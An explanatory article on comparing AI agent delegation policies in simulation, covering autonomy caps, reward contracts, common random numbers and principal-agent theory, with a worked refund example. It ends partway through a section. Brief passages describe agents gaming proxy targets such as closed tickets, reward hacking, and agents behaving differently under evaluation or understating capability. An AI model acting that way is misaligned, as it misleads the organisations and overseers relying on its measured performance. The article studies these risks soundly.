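# Testing AI delegation policies in simulation before deployment

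## What a delegation policy is and how a simulation compares several

A delegation policy is the set of rules under which an organisation lets an AI agent act. An AI agent is software, now usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as issuing a refund, answering a call or changing a booking. The policy has two parts: an autonomy limit, which sets what the agent may do without human approval, and a reward contract, which sets the measure used to score the agent or to pay the firm that supplies it. The organisation, which economists call the principal, bears the results of whichever policy it chooses, and it usually has to choose before it has seen the agent deal with its own customers. Simulation lets it compare policies first. A program called the simulator generates cases and computes what would follow from each decision about them.

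The Commonwealth Bank of Australia publicly reversed a decision of this kind in 2025. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that an AI voice bot on its inbound enquiries line would replace, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank's reason, according to the trade outlet ITPro, was that the bot had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week. About three weeks later the bank decided to keep the 45 roles. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who conceded that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

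According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls had been rising all along. Members told the union that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, and the union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months. The union was a party to the dispute, and it complains that the bank would not disclose call volumes, so outsiders cannot easily check either side's figures. Both claims could be true if the bank meant calls that the bot took off its staff and the union meant calls arriving. For example, a bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while demand grows by 3,000. The bank needed to compare the workload its staff would face with the bot and 45 fewer colleagues with the workload they would face without the change, but it could only ever observe one of the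 two. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), a benchmark of simulated contact centres, starts from this difficulty.

The reversal is only weak evidence that such work shouldn't be automated at all. By May 2026, a different system at the same bank, a text chatbot, was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without an employee, and an outsourcing firm had reportedly cut hundreds of chat-support jobs, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The 2025 mistake looks more like a misjudgment of how much work one particular bot would leave for people in the months after the decision.

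### Autonomy limits

The simplest autonomy limit is a number, such as a cap of 100 euros on any refund the agent grants alone. Other limits cap time and resources, and *Agent Contracts* (2026) offers a formal way to specify these budgets for each agent. An organisation can also list what an agent may and may not do. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes sorting actions into three tiers (autonomous, advisory and prohibited). Its main example is an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must review them. It may never sign a discharge order or alter a standing medication order, whatever instructions it receives. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme in consultation with two senior practitioners and have yet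 to validate it on real systems.

They add two limits that a plain list of permitted actions leaves out. One is a stop condition, which sets a maximum number of attempts, a deadline, or a level of uncertainty at which the agent must give up control. The discharge agent, for example, must do so when missing chart data has gone unresolved for two hours. The other is a ban on certain combinations of tools. An agent that may read patient records and send email can, in effect, email patient records, even though neither permission looks alarming by itself.

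An autonomy limit must also specify what the agent does when it reaches the limit. Usually it escalates, handing the decision to a human instead of acting. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope" in which the agent acts freely. At the boundary the agent asks, and outside it the agent either escalates or does nothing. Often the software can only estimate whether an action falls within the rules. The agent may then act only if the estimated probability clears a threshold, which never falls as the action gets more serious. A 90% probability might be enough to resend an invoice but not to close an account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) puts similar weight on whether the action can be undone. Under its approach, a financial trade, a deleted database or an email to an outsider would be controlled more strictly than a draft.

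Every limit on the agent creates work for people. A lower refund cap, for example, sends more claims to staff, who cost money, get tired and make mistakes. A tighter limit is therefore not always safer, and a simulator that models only the agent will miss the added staff costs and errors.

### Three meanings of "reward contract"

The phrase can refer to a training reward, a target stated in the agent's instructions, or a payment to a supplier. People easily switch between these meanings, and a simulation has to handle each one differently.

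A training reward is a number that the training process computes from the agent's behaviour and uses to adjust the model. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish two ways it can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the designers give the system an incomplete or mistaken objective. In reward hacking, the system exploits a loophole in the reward signal to score well while defeating the designers' purpose. Both arise because the reward is nearly always a proxy measure, which stands in for what the principal wants but can rise without achieving it. An organisation that buys a finished agent may not know its training reward and generally cannot change it. To compare two training rewards in simulation, the organisation needs a version of the agent trained with each.

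A stated target does not change the model. It is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "close as many tickets as possible" or "keep the net cost of refunds low". The organisation can rewrite it in a minute and run the simulation again, which makes it the easiest kind of reward contract to test. It is still a proxy measure, however. Arora and colleagues sketch a code-review agent whose success criteria include drafting comments on at least 90% of flagged lines, and an agent could reach that figure by writing a worthless comment on every line.

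A payment rule affects an AI agent through the firm that supplies it. If a supplier earns a fee for each ticket its agent closes, it has a reason to tune the product towards closing tickets, even if the model has no information about the fee. It can do this through its choice of model, its instructions or the point at which the agent escalates. Running today's agent under two payment rules would give identical results, so the buyer could not compare the rules. The simulation therefore has to include how the supplier would respond, which is the kind of question that economists' formal models of delegation address.

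### The comparison, step by step

The organisation first lists the configurations, each of which pairs a limit with a contract, so three limits and two contracts give six. The list should also include current practice and simpler alternatives to agents, because a comparison of agents alone cannot show that one of those options is better. When Arora and colleagues apply their own criteria to the code-review agent, they find that the work is largely predictable and the projected gain small, and they reject the agent in favour of a simpler language-model pipeline.

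Next, the simulation fixes the cases before any run, so that every configuration gets the same claims, calls or patients. The mix roughly matches the proportions the organisation expects and includes enough rare and expensive cases to test how each configuration handles them. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) also holds the forecasts and the scoring rule constant across six policies, so that only the rule for granting authority differs. If twenty caps are tried on one set of cases, the best result is partly due to luck, so the winning cap needs to be scored again on fresh cases.

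Then the organisation runs every configuration on the same random draws. A simulator uses random numbers for whatever it does not model in detail: the size of the next claim, whether it is genuine, whether a clerk misses the forgery. If each configuration gets its own numbers, one of them may simply face an easier month. Write X and Y for the outcomes of two configurations and Z for the difference between them. The variance of the difference is

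$$\mathrm{var}[Z] = \mathrm{var}[X] + \mathrm{var}[Y] - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(X,Y).$$

Shared draws normally make X and Y rise and fall together, which raises their covariance and reduces the noise in the difference. This technique is called common random numbers. According to *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), which covers models of a factory, a call centre and a cross-docking warehouse, the aim is to attribute differences to the alternatives and not to chance, and the only way to learn how much the technique saved is to repeat the runs without it.

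Starting both runs from the same seed, the number that initialises the random generator, is usually not enough to remove random noise from the comparison. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using epidemic models. Both runs read the same sequence of numbers, but once one run uses a number that the other does not, every later number can be used for a different purpose. The resulting noise can make a vaccine appear to increase disease. In a refund simulator, if each staff review draws a random number to set its duration, this problem would begin at the first claim that one cap sends to staff and another leaves with the agent. After that claim, the two runs would effectively simulate different months.

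Klein and colleagues' remedy gives each type of decision its own stream of random numbers, moves that stream to a known position at every time step, and assigns each simulated person a fixed slot in it. Each decision about each person at each time step then gets the same draw in every run. In some of their applications, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold. Those applications were disease models, and the reduction could be quite different for a simulated refund desk or call centre.

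Language models add their own randomness because they choose each successive token (a word or part of a word) by a weighted draw. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) made several models share those draws. Two identical copies of a model then give the same answers, whereas with separate draws they can get different questions right and so look like different models. On standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic and coding, the method reached the same conclusions as separate sampling with up to 75% fewer samples. This reduction occurs when models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions under the same draws, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it mainly between closely related models. Two configurations that run one model under different instructions might be similar enough, though their outputs will probably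 diverge over a long task. When judges compare answers in pairs instead of marking them right or wrong, shared and separate draws can produce different rankings, however many samples the evaluator collects.

Sharing random draws across configurations takes luck out of the comparison without changing any configuration's average result. It does not correct errors in the simulator itself, such as callers who are more patient than real ones.

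Each run should record several outcomes, since the one the contract rewards is the most likely to look good. Siddiqui and Perera's contact-centre benchmark records hang-ups, waiting time, handling time, repeat contacts and staff cost. A voice bot judged only on the number of calls it handles without staff could pass easily while repeat contacts rose.

Finally, the organisation expresses every result as a difference from current practice on the same draws and compares it with a threshold it wrote down beforehand. For the discharge agent, Arora and colleagues suggest a cut of at least 20% in discharge delays, measured over 90 patient episodes. They argue that without a figure fixed in advance, no result could show that the decision to use an agent was wrong.

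### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A shop receives 1,000 refund claims a month, spread evenly from 0 to 200 euros. An agent decides every claim up to a cap of c euros, and staff review the rest at 6 euros each. Staff wrongly pay 1% of the claims they review. How often the agent wrongly pays depends on its reward contract, here a target stated in its instructions. It wrongly pays 4% of its claims when told to keep net cost low and 10% when told to close tickets, perhaps because approving a doubtful claim closes the ticket at once, while refusing it brings the customer back.

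There are five claims for every euro of the range, so the agent decides 5c claims, and their average value is c/2. Together they are worth 2.5c² euros out of a monthly total of 100,000. If the agent wrongly pays a share e of them, the monthly cost is

$$6(1000 - 5c) + 0.01(100000 - 2.5c^2) + 2.5\,e\,c^2.$$

The terms are staff time, staff errors and agent errors. The total is 7000 − 30c + 0.075c² when e is 4%, and 7000 − 30c + 0.225c² when e is 10%. This assumes that the agent is free to run and that errors are equally common on large and small claims. It also leaves out the cost of refusing an honest customer, which would be a bad omission in practice.

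| Cap (euros) | Monthly cost, net-cost contract | Monthly cost, tickets-closed contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (staff decide everything) | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 66.67 | 5,333 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 4,750 | 6,250 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The best cap is 200 euros under the net-cost contract and about 67 euros under the tickets-closed contract. For a claim of c euros, staff cost 6 + 0.01c euros, including their errors, and the agent costs e × c euros, where e is its error rate. The agent is therefore cheaper for claims below 6/(e − 0.01) euros, which is 200 at the 4% error rate under the net-cost contract and 66.67 at the 10% rate under the tickets-closed contract.

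The shop has to test caps and contracts together, because testing either alone can mislead. Suppose it tests caps only under the net-cost contract and settles on 200 euros. Later, a manager who wants to clear a backlog changes the agent's target to tickets closed but leaves the cap at 200. The agent closes tickets quickly, but the monthly cost rises from 4,000 to 10,000 euros, which is 3,000 more than the shop paid with no agent. Under the tickets-closed contract, any cap above about 133 euros is worse than having no agent. If the shop instead compared the contracts only at a cap of 67 euros, they would differ by just 667 euros a month, and the choice between them would look minor.

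Using the same random draws for each policy reduces the number of simulated months needed, even in a problem this small. Under the tickets-closed contract, caps of 66.67 and 100 euros differ by 250 euros in expected monthly cost. With separate draws, random variation in which claims go wrong means that the difference in a single simulated month has a standard deviation of about 660 euros. If each claim instead has one fixed draw that decides whether whoever handles it makes an error, only the claims between the two caps can come out differently, and the standard deviation falls to about 310 euros. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 50 euros takes about 175 simulated months with separate draws and 39 with shared ones.

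The example needed no simulation because it gave the error rates. A real shop would have to estimate the 4% and the 10% in a simulation, by running the agent under each contract on claims to which the shop already knows the right answer. Small errors in these estimates matter little. If the true rate under the net-cost contract were 5%, the best cap would be 150 euros, and a shop that kept its cap at 200 would lose only 250 euros a month, but it would lose 4,000 euros a month if the true rate were 10%.

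## What economic theory says about limits and rewards

The best cap in the refund example depended on how the agent erred under each contract. Economists were studying that dependence decades before AI agents existed, using employees, regulators and juries as the agents. Their models are far simpler than a real refund desk, but they give exact answers and show which quantities an organisation would have to estimate to apply the models.

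### The best cap for a biased agent

Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). The agent knows something the principal does not, and the two want different things. No money changes hands, so the principal can only restrict what the agent may choose. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes the version that later work uses as its benchmark. The right action, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent observes it. The principal wants θ, while the agent wants θ + b, where b is a fixed positive number called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it wanted. For example, θ could be the compensation a customer deserves, as a fraction of the largest amount on offer, and b could be the agent's excess generosity.

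Suppose the principal forbids every action above a cap c. The agent takes θ + b where the cap allows it and c otherwise. When θ is below c − b, the action is too high by b and the principal loses b². When θ is higher than that, the agent takes c and the principal loses (c − θ)². The expected loss is therefore

$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = b^2(c-b) + \frac{(1-c)^3 + b^3}{3}.$$

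The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², which is negative for caps below 1 − b and positive for caps above it. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, provided the bias is below one half. With a larger bias, the principal does best to fix the action at 0.5.

A cap of 1 − b binds whenever θ is above 1 − 2b, and the right action in those cases averages 1 − b. The best cap therefore equals the average right action in the cases where it binds. With squared losses, this also holds for other distributions of θ and for biases that vary from case to case, which makes it a convenient check on simulated results. If the right actions in the capped cases average more than the cap, the cap is too tight.

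The expected loss is b² − 4b³/3 at the best cap and b² with full delegation. With no delegation, the principal always chooses 0.5, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, 1/12.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss, no delegation | Loss, full delegation | Loss, best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
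| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

At a bias of 0.3, an agent without a cap is worse than no agent, but a capped agent is better than either. A company that compared only an uncapped agent with no agent would reject an agent that would be useful with a cap.

The cap does not have to be exact. With a bias of 0.2, a cap of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.031 and a cap of 0.7 gives 0.032, both close to the minimum of 0.029. A cap that is too low raises the loss more than one that is too high by the same amount, and at 0.6 the loss is 0.040, the same as with no cap.

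If the principal doesn't know the agent's bias, the best single cap in this model is one minus the root mean square of the possible biases. For example, if the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best cap is about 0.78, only slightly lower than the 0.80 for a known bias of 0.2. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that one cap for all agents is the best rule when the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors do disproportionate harm. When it is less concave, the principal gains by offering different terms of discretion, so that agents with different preferences choose different terms.

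### When one cap is not the best rule

A cap forbids only the highest actions. When there are just a few kinds of case, the principal can sometimes do better by forbidding some middle actions too. Suppose complaints deserve a refund of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the agent's bias is 0.2. Under a cap of 1, the agent pays 0.2 on every worthless complaint, and the average loss is 0.02. If the principal bans partial refunds, the agent pays 0 on those complaints, because 0 is closer than 1 to the 0.2 it wants. It then takes the right action every time. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a judge who tells jurors not to convict on a lesser charge as a compromise when they doubt the greater one.

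Ball and Gao (2024) give another reason for a gap in the permitted options. In their model, the agent must first gather information at its own cost. An uninformed agent tends to pick something in the middle, so removing the middle options gives it more reason to gather information. In *Delegation with Endogenous States*, Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon study a similar tension between discretion, which lets the agent adapt to circumstances, and limits, which induce it to work harder. Both arguments apply only if the agent bears the cost of its own effort. A supplier that pays for every document its software reads does, but the software on its own may not.

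A principal who delegates several decisions can cap their total instead of capping each one. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) analyses two decisions on which the agent has the same bias. It finds that, in a uniform example with a bias of one half or more, separate caps would remove all discretion, while a limit on the sum preserves some and is optimal. The agent wants too much of both by the same amount, so it has no reason to distort the split between them. Fixing the total at its average ideal value and leaving the split to the agent reduces the expected loss from 0.167 to 0.083. A refund desk could apply this by giving an agent a weekly budget instead of a very low cap on each claim.

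These results depend on their assumptions. *Random Cap* (2026) finds that the rule with the best worst-case payoff is a cap drawn at random. The paper treats its assumption of squared loss mainly as a mathematical convenience and its assumption of constant bias as the more serious economic restriction. If the bias varies with the case, the principal may need a floor as well as a cap. An AI agent could easily be too generous on small claims and too strict on large ones, and an average bias near zero would then hide both errors.

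### Who decides in practice

A rule that staff must approve every action can be a weaker limit than it looks if they lack the information to judge what they approve. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. If an agent drafts each refund decision and a clerk has forty seconds to sign it, the clerk holds the formal authority. But she can't check much in that time, so she will approve nearly everything, and the agent in effect decides.

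*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. A simulation should therefore model what reviewers can find out in the time they have. A simulation in which reviewers catch every bad proposal will overrate any policy that relies on their approval.

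Aghion and Tirole describe a trade-off in which giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. Overruling software does not discourage it, though the staff who work with it may lose motivation. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) apply similar reasoning to the choice between a human and an AI decision-maker, and argue that giving the AI authority weakens the incentive of staff to stay informed.

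A small calculation shows how that could spoil a comparison of caps. Suppose a clerk benefits from knowing the refund rules only on claims she decides, and each further bit of knowledge takes her more effort to acquire than the last. If that marginal effort rises linearly, her knowledge is proportional to the number of claims that reach her. Moving half of them to the agent halves her knowledge, including on the difficult claims that the agent escalates. The refund example excludes this effect because it holds the staff error rate at 1% for every cap. The effect could be weak where audits or professional pride keep people informed, but theory alone isn't enough to determine how weak.

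### Paying for a measured result

Holmström and Milgrom warn in their classic paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong pay for a task the principal can measure draws effort away from tasks it cannot measure.

A stripped-down version shows why. Let t₁ be work on the measured task, such as closing tickets, and t₂ work on the unmeasured one, such as getting the answer right. The agent's cost is

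$$\tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + k\,t_1t_2 - m(t_1+t_2).$$

The number m reflects some willingness to do both tasks without a bonus. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how far work on one task makes work on the other more costly. If the principal pays a fee α for each unit of t₁, the agent works on each task until the marginal cost equals the pay:

$$t_1 + k t_2 = m + \alpha, \qquad t_2 + k t_1 = m.$$

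Solving these equations gives

$$t_1 = \frac{m(1-k)+\alpha}{1-k^2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{m(1-k)-k\alpha}{1-k^2}.$$

A higher fee raises the measured work and lowers the unmeasured work. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the principal of a unit of each. The fee that maximises total value minus the agent's costs is then

$$\alpha^* = B_1 - kB_2.$$

Suppose a closed ticket is worth 1 euro and k is 0.5. If accuracy had no value, the right fee per ticket would be the full euro. If a unit of accuracy is worth 1.50 euros, the fee falls to 25 cents. At 2 euros it falls to zero, and the principal should pay a flat amount even though it can count tickets accurately. Holmström and Milgrom's full model also includes risk, and the noisier the measure, the weaker the reward should be.

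The principal has to find a way to observe the task that is hard to measure or accept weak incentives, because measuring the easy task better does not solve this problem. Limits can also help. For example, an agent that must cite the relevant policy before closing a ticket has fewer ways to trade accuracy for speed.

### Weighing misalignment against accuracy and reach

In Holmström's model, the agent knows exactly which action is right. Real agents make mistakes, but organisations use them because they may make fewer mistakes than the alternative. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines three considerations in one framework: how far the agent's values differ from the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the options and problems available to it.

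In their first example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal may open it or leave it shut for a payoff of 0. Deciding alone, she opens every box and averages 2. An expert would learn one value that is not in the box before deciding. If he shared her aims, she would average 2.33 by letting him decide. But he values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so she would average only 1.92. His information raises her average by 0.33 but his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she does slightly better by keeping the decision.

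The framework expresses such comparisons as a score. For a decision rule D and a distribution μ of problems, let L be the expected loss from wrong decisions and G the expected gain from right ones. The score is

$$S^{\mu}(D) = L^{\mu}(D) - G^{\mu}(D),$$

and lower is better. The principal delegates if the agent's score, on the problems the agent would face, is no higher than her own score on the problems she would face. In the clearest example, principal and agent have the same beliefs and values, but she can reach three boxes and he can reach five, including two that never lose money. Her score is −0.11 and his is −1.57. In plain payoffs, she averages 0.67 a box and he averages 1.9. An agent that can search every supplier's catalogue overnight might have an advantage of this kind over a buyer with three phone numbers.

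The score needs careful handling. In the first example, Herrmann and colleagues report −0.917 for the expert and −2.0 for the principal, but their table of outcomes implies −1.83 for the expert, which is much closer to the principal's score. In another example, the score favours hiring an expert who charges a 50-dollar fee, even though, on the stated payoffs, the principal would lose about 27 dollars on average by hiring him and nothing by doing nothing. The calculation credits the expert with each loss he avoids, including the fee, but never charges the fee on boxes that stay shut. An organisation can keep the three considerations and compare expected payoffs directly.

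The general theorem is more robust than the scoring examples. A principal should hand over every possible decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead her to agree with its ranking of any two options. Almost no agent will meet that condition. She therefore has to justify delegation for a particular class of decisions, and a simulated test on refunds is weak evidence of whether the same agent should handle complaints against staff.

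### Contracts with the firm behind the agent

A buyer of AI services usually can't see which model did the work. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, point out that this gives providers a reason to secretly substitute a cheaper model. Paying by the token doesn't prevent this. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, ask what happens if the provider instead receives a share s of the result's value.

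Their supplier chooses a model and a number of tokens, x, to spend on each task. Accuracy rises with x at a diminishing rate towards a ceiling M:

$$q = M(1 - e^{-rx}).$$

The supplier pays p per token and buys more until the next token would cost more than the supplier's share s of the resulting improvement. If s is below a minimum share τ = p/(Mr), the supplier spends nothing on that model. Above the minimum, accuracy is M(1 − τ/s). A better model with a higher price per token typically has a higher minimum share, so the supplier chooses the cheaper model when s is low. Once s is high enough for the better model's extra accuracy to earn the supplier more than it costs, the supplier switches and accuracy jumps.

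Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. One of their six pairings on MATH consists of the one-billion-parameter and three-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. With the fitted values, the buyer's best share is about 14% if the supplier stays with the smaller model. Accuracy is then 43%, and the buyer keeps value worth 37 points of accuracy. Raising the share to 30% lifts accuracy only to 47%, and the buyer keeps 33 points. At about 37%, the supplier switches to the larger model, accuracy rises to 70%, and the buyer keeps 45 points. A buyer who tested only shares of 10%, 20% and 30% would wrongly conclude that paying more isn't worthwhile.

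To test the predicted thresholds, they trained a simple learning algorithm to play the supplier for 2,000 rounds.

| MATH pairing (cheaper model, dearer model) | Predicted switching share | Learned switching share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B, 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 |
| Llama 1B, DeepSeek R1 1.5B | above 1 | always the cheaper model |
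| DeepSeek R1 1.5B, Gemma 4 E4B | none | always the dearer model |

The learned thresholds are within about 12% of the predicted ones, and the two pairings predicted never to switch did not. This is good evidence that the algebra describes a profit-seeking supplier with these cost curves. The results don't show how often real suppliers face such a threshold, because Sreenivas and Larson chose the more expensive model's price in most pairings so that a switch would occur. They also assume that checking the answers is free, which is reasonable for mathematics problems with known solutions but doubtful for most office work.

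Saig and colleagues drop that assumption. In their contracts, the buyer makes a cheap, rough check first and pays for a thorough one only when the first result warrants it. In one of their examples, good work costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, which leaves a surplus of 1 to share. But the buyer can tell good work from bad only through an inspection that also costs 1. That uses up the surplus, so the buyer gains nothing by hiring anyone. In the model, the buyer can drive the cost of inspection towards zero by inspecting one job in a thousand at random and promising an enormous payment if it is good. Saig and colleagues regard that as unrealistic, and they restore sensible results by limiting what the buyer can promise.

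### Do these models apply to AI agents at all?

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives designed for people will work on AI agents. Bonuses and penalties work because people have interests of their own. An AI agent has no use for a bonus, and giving it self-interest would create the conflict that the bonus was meant to resolve. Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong fault. Unlike a chief executive who enriches himself at shareholders' expense, an AI customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation is trying to do its job. Kolt writes, "Such agents lack competence, not motivation."

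This is a strong objection to paying the agent, but it doesn't undermine the theory of limits. The derivation of the best cap doesn't depend on why the agent chooses θ + b, which could be greed, a habit picked up in training or a misreading of the refund rules. But the benefit of a cap does depend on whether the errors run in one direction. Suppose an erratic agent is too high by 0.2 half the time and too low by 0.2 the other half. Without a cap, its loss is 0.040, the same as for the agent with a constant bias of 0.2. The best cap is 0.8 for both, but it reduces the loss only to 0.035 for the erratic agent, compared with 0.029 for the biased one, because it stops none of the errors on the low side. Escalating the cases on which the erratic agent is least reliable would probably help more.

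The supplier is a firm, so it does respond to money. It also partly chooses how competent the agent is, since it decides which model to run and how many tokens to use. In Sreenivas and Larson's Llama pairing, the buyer who pays a 30% share gets correct answers 47% of the time and might reasonably conclude that the agent is incompetent. A slightly better contract would have raised that to 70%. Kolt's distinction is sound for a given model, but a buyer who sees only the failures can't tell whether the supplier could have done better.

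The multitask problem can also arise in training, even if the model doesn't care about money, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the score counts closed tickets and not accuracy, training can push the model to close tickets at the expense of accuracy. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for the buyer's position, in which the organisation delegates to a system whose boundaries the vendor has already set and new instructions cannot move. His experiments included a version of an open-weight model that had gone through alignment training, which tunes a model towards values the developer chooses. That version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave good reason to. An organisation whose policy calls for such changes may have to choose a different vendor.

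Agents themselves may also, in a sense, respond to incentives. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes what an agent can do (capability) from what the rules permit it to do (authorisation), and treats future permissions as a reward for present conduct. This assumes that the agent's training or instructions make it act to gain or keep permissions. Such an agent would also have a reason to behave differently under evaluation. Tian draws on earlier work in which a capable agent can imitate a less capable one but not the reverse, so a poor test result may understate what the agent can do.

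Kolt's objection does change which remedy an organisation should look for first. When the model can't handle an unfamiliar case, no payment rule will help it decide, so the organisation needs a limit that sends the case to someone who can handle it. Payment matters earlier, when the supplier decides what to build and run.

### What theory leaves to be measured

The first unknown is the agent's bias under each reward contract. The refund example needed only error rates, but estimating a bias means recording the direction and size of each error. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, a hundred cases give an estimate of a constant bias with a standard error of 0.03. In the Holmström model with a bias of 0.2, misplacing the cap by 0.03 adds only about 0.0002 to the expected loss. It is harder to tell whether the bias stays the same for large cases, where the cap binds, because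 a random sample of routine work may contain very few of them.

The organisation also needs to know how much harm errors cause. Under squared loss, doubling the size of an error quadruples the harm. Overpaying a refund costs roughly the amount overpaid, while wrongly deleting a customer database could do more harm than any formula would suggest. The best cap can change considerably with the relationship between error size and harm, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

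The rate k at which rewarded work crowds out other work is easier to estimate in simulation than in live operation, where the other work is by definition unmeasured. In a simulator, the evaluator knows whether each customer deserved the refund and can measure how accuracy falls as the reward for closing tickets rises. The estimate depends on how realistic the simulated customers are, but the live system may provide no measurement at all.

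The supplier's response to a new contract depends on costs that only the supplier knows. A buyer can vary the assumed costs and see whether the ranking of contracts stays the same, or ask for a trial under each payment rule. Staff respond even more slowly. The clerk's knowledge of the refund rules would decline over months as she handled fewer claims, so estimating that decline requires observing people for at least that long.

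## Simulations in which the AI agent is a mathematical model

In these simulations, the agent is a set of equations. One equation might give its chance of making a mistake, and another the effort it makes for a given bonus. An organisation that doesn't yet know an agent's bias, or how a reward would change its behaviour, can assume values for both and compute the outcome. Simulating thousands of tasks takes very little computation, but the choice of equations may already determine the result.

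A model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is small enough to show how. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without human review, c the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The model assumes that errors spread through other unreviewed actions, which multiplies the harm by 1 + βa. The expected cost per action is

$$T(a) = (1-a)c + ah(1+\beta a),$$

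and the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is (c − h)/(2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a review costs 1 and an unreviewed action does 0.8 of harm. If β is 1.5, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 0.08, so people should review nearly everything. If β is zero, the agent should have full autonomy, since 0.8 is less than 1. An organisation that assumed β was zero when it was 1.5 would expect a cost of 0.80 per action but incur 2.00. With these costs, full autonomy has the lowest total cost only when β is at most 0.125. That threshold is more useful than either optimum, because the organisation can look for evidence about whether the agent's β is above or below it.

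### No benchmark crosses limits with contracts

The refund example showed why limits and contracts need testing together. No published benchmark appears to run every combination of several limits and several contracts on the same cases. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of factorial design for the parts of an agent system, varying the model, interface, memory policy, verifier and retry budget independently, but it doesn't extend the idea to payment.

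Existing simulations cover parts of the grid. Saig and colleagues vary how a buyer pays and inspects, but not what the agent may do. In one of their experiments, a longer follow-up test generally reduced the supplier's profit and cost the buyer more to run. *Selection as Power* (2026) combines rewards with a limit on each agent's authority, but its evaluator never makes a mistake. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) comes closest, with four arrangements that differ in both authority and reward, but several things change at once between them, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of the authority limit from that of the contract.

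### Authority that follows the evidence

Matthew Dixon's *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* keeps the objective fixed and varies the rule for granting authority. In simulated financial markets, an AI recommends one investment position and a conventional process, which the organisation has already validated, recommends another. The organisation takes a weighted average:

$$u = \alpha u_{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)u_{\text{ref}}.$$

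The weight α is the autonomy limit. At 0 the organisation ignores the AI, and at 1 it follows the AI completely.

Dixon compares six rules for setting α. Static delegation keeps α fixed. A confidence threshold uses the AI's stated confidence, and reliability-only delegation uses the AI's past record. Bayesian shrinkage pulls the decision towards the conventional process. Another rule imitates SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risk of models. Dixon's adaptive policy treats the true state of the market as hidden, estimates it from noisy evidence, and picks the α with the best expected long-run score.

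That score is the governance utility. In each period it is

$$r = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda_1\,\mathrm{Risk} - \lambda_2\,\alpha B - \lambda_3\lVert u-u_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lambda_4 C.$$

The organisation gains the expected return R minus penalties for operational risk, for trusting the AI when the situation is unclear, for departing from the conventional process, and for the cost C of intervening. The λs weight the penalties. The term B, which Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, equals H(1 + D)L, where H is the organisation's uncertainty about the state of the market, D is how far its beliefs have just moved, and L is the loss it expects.

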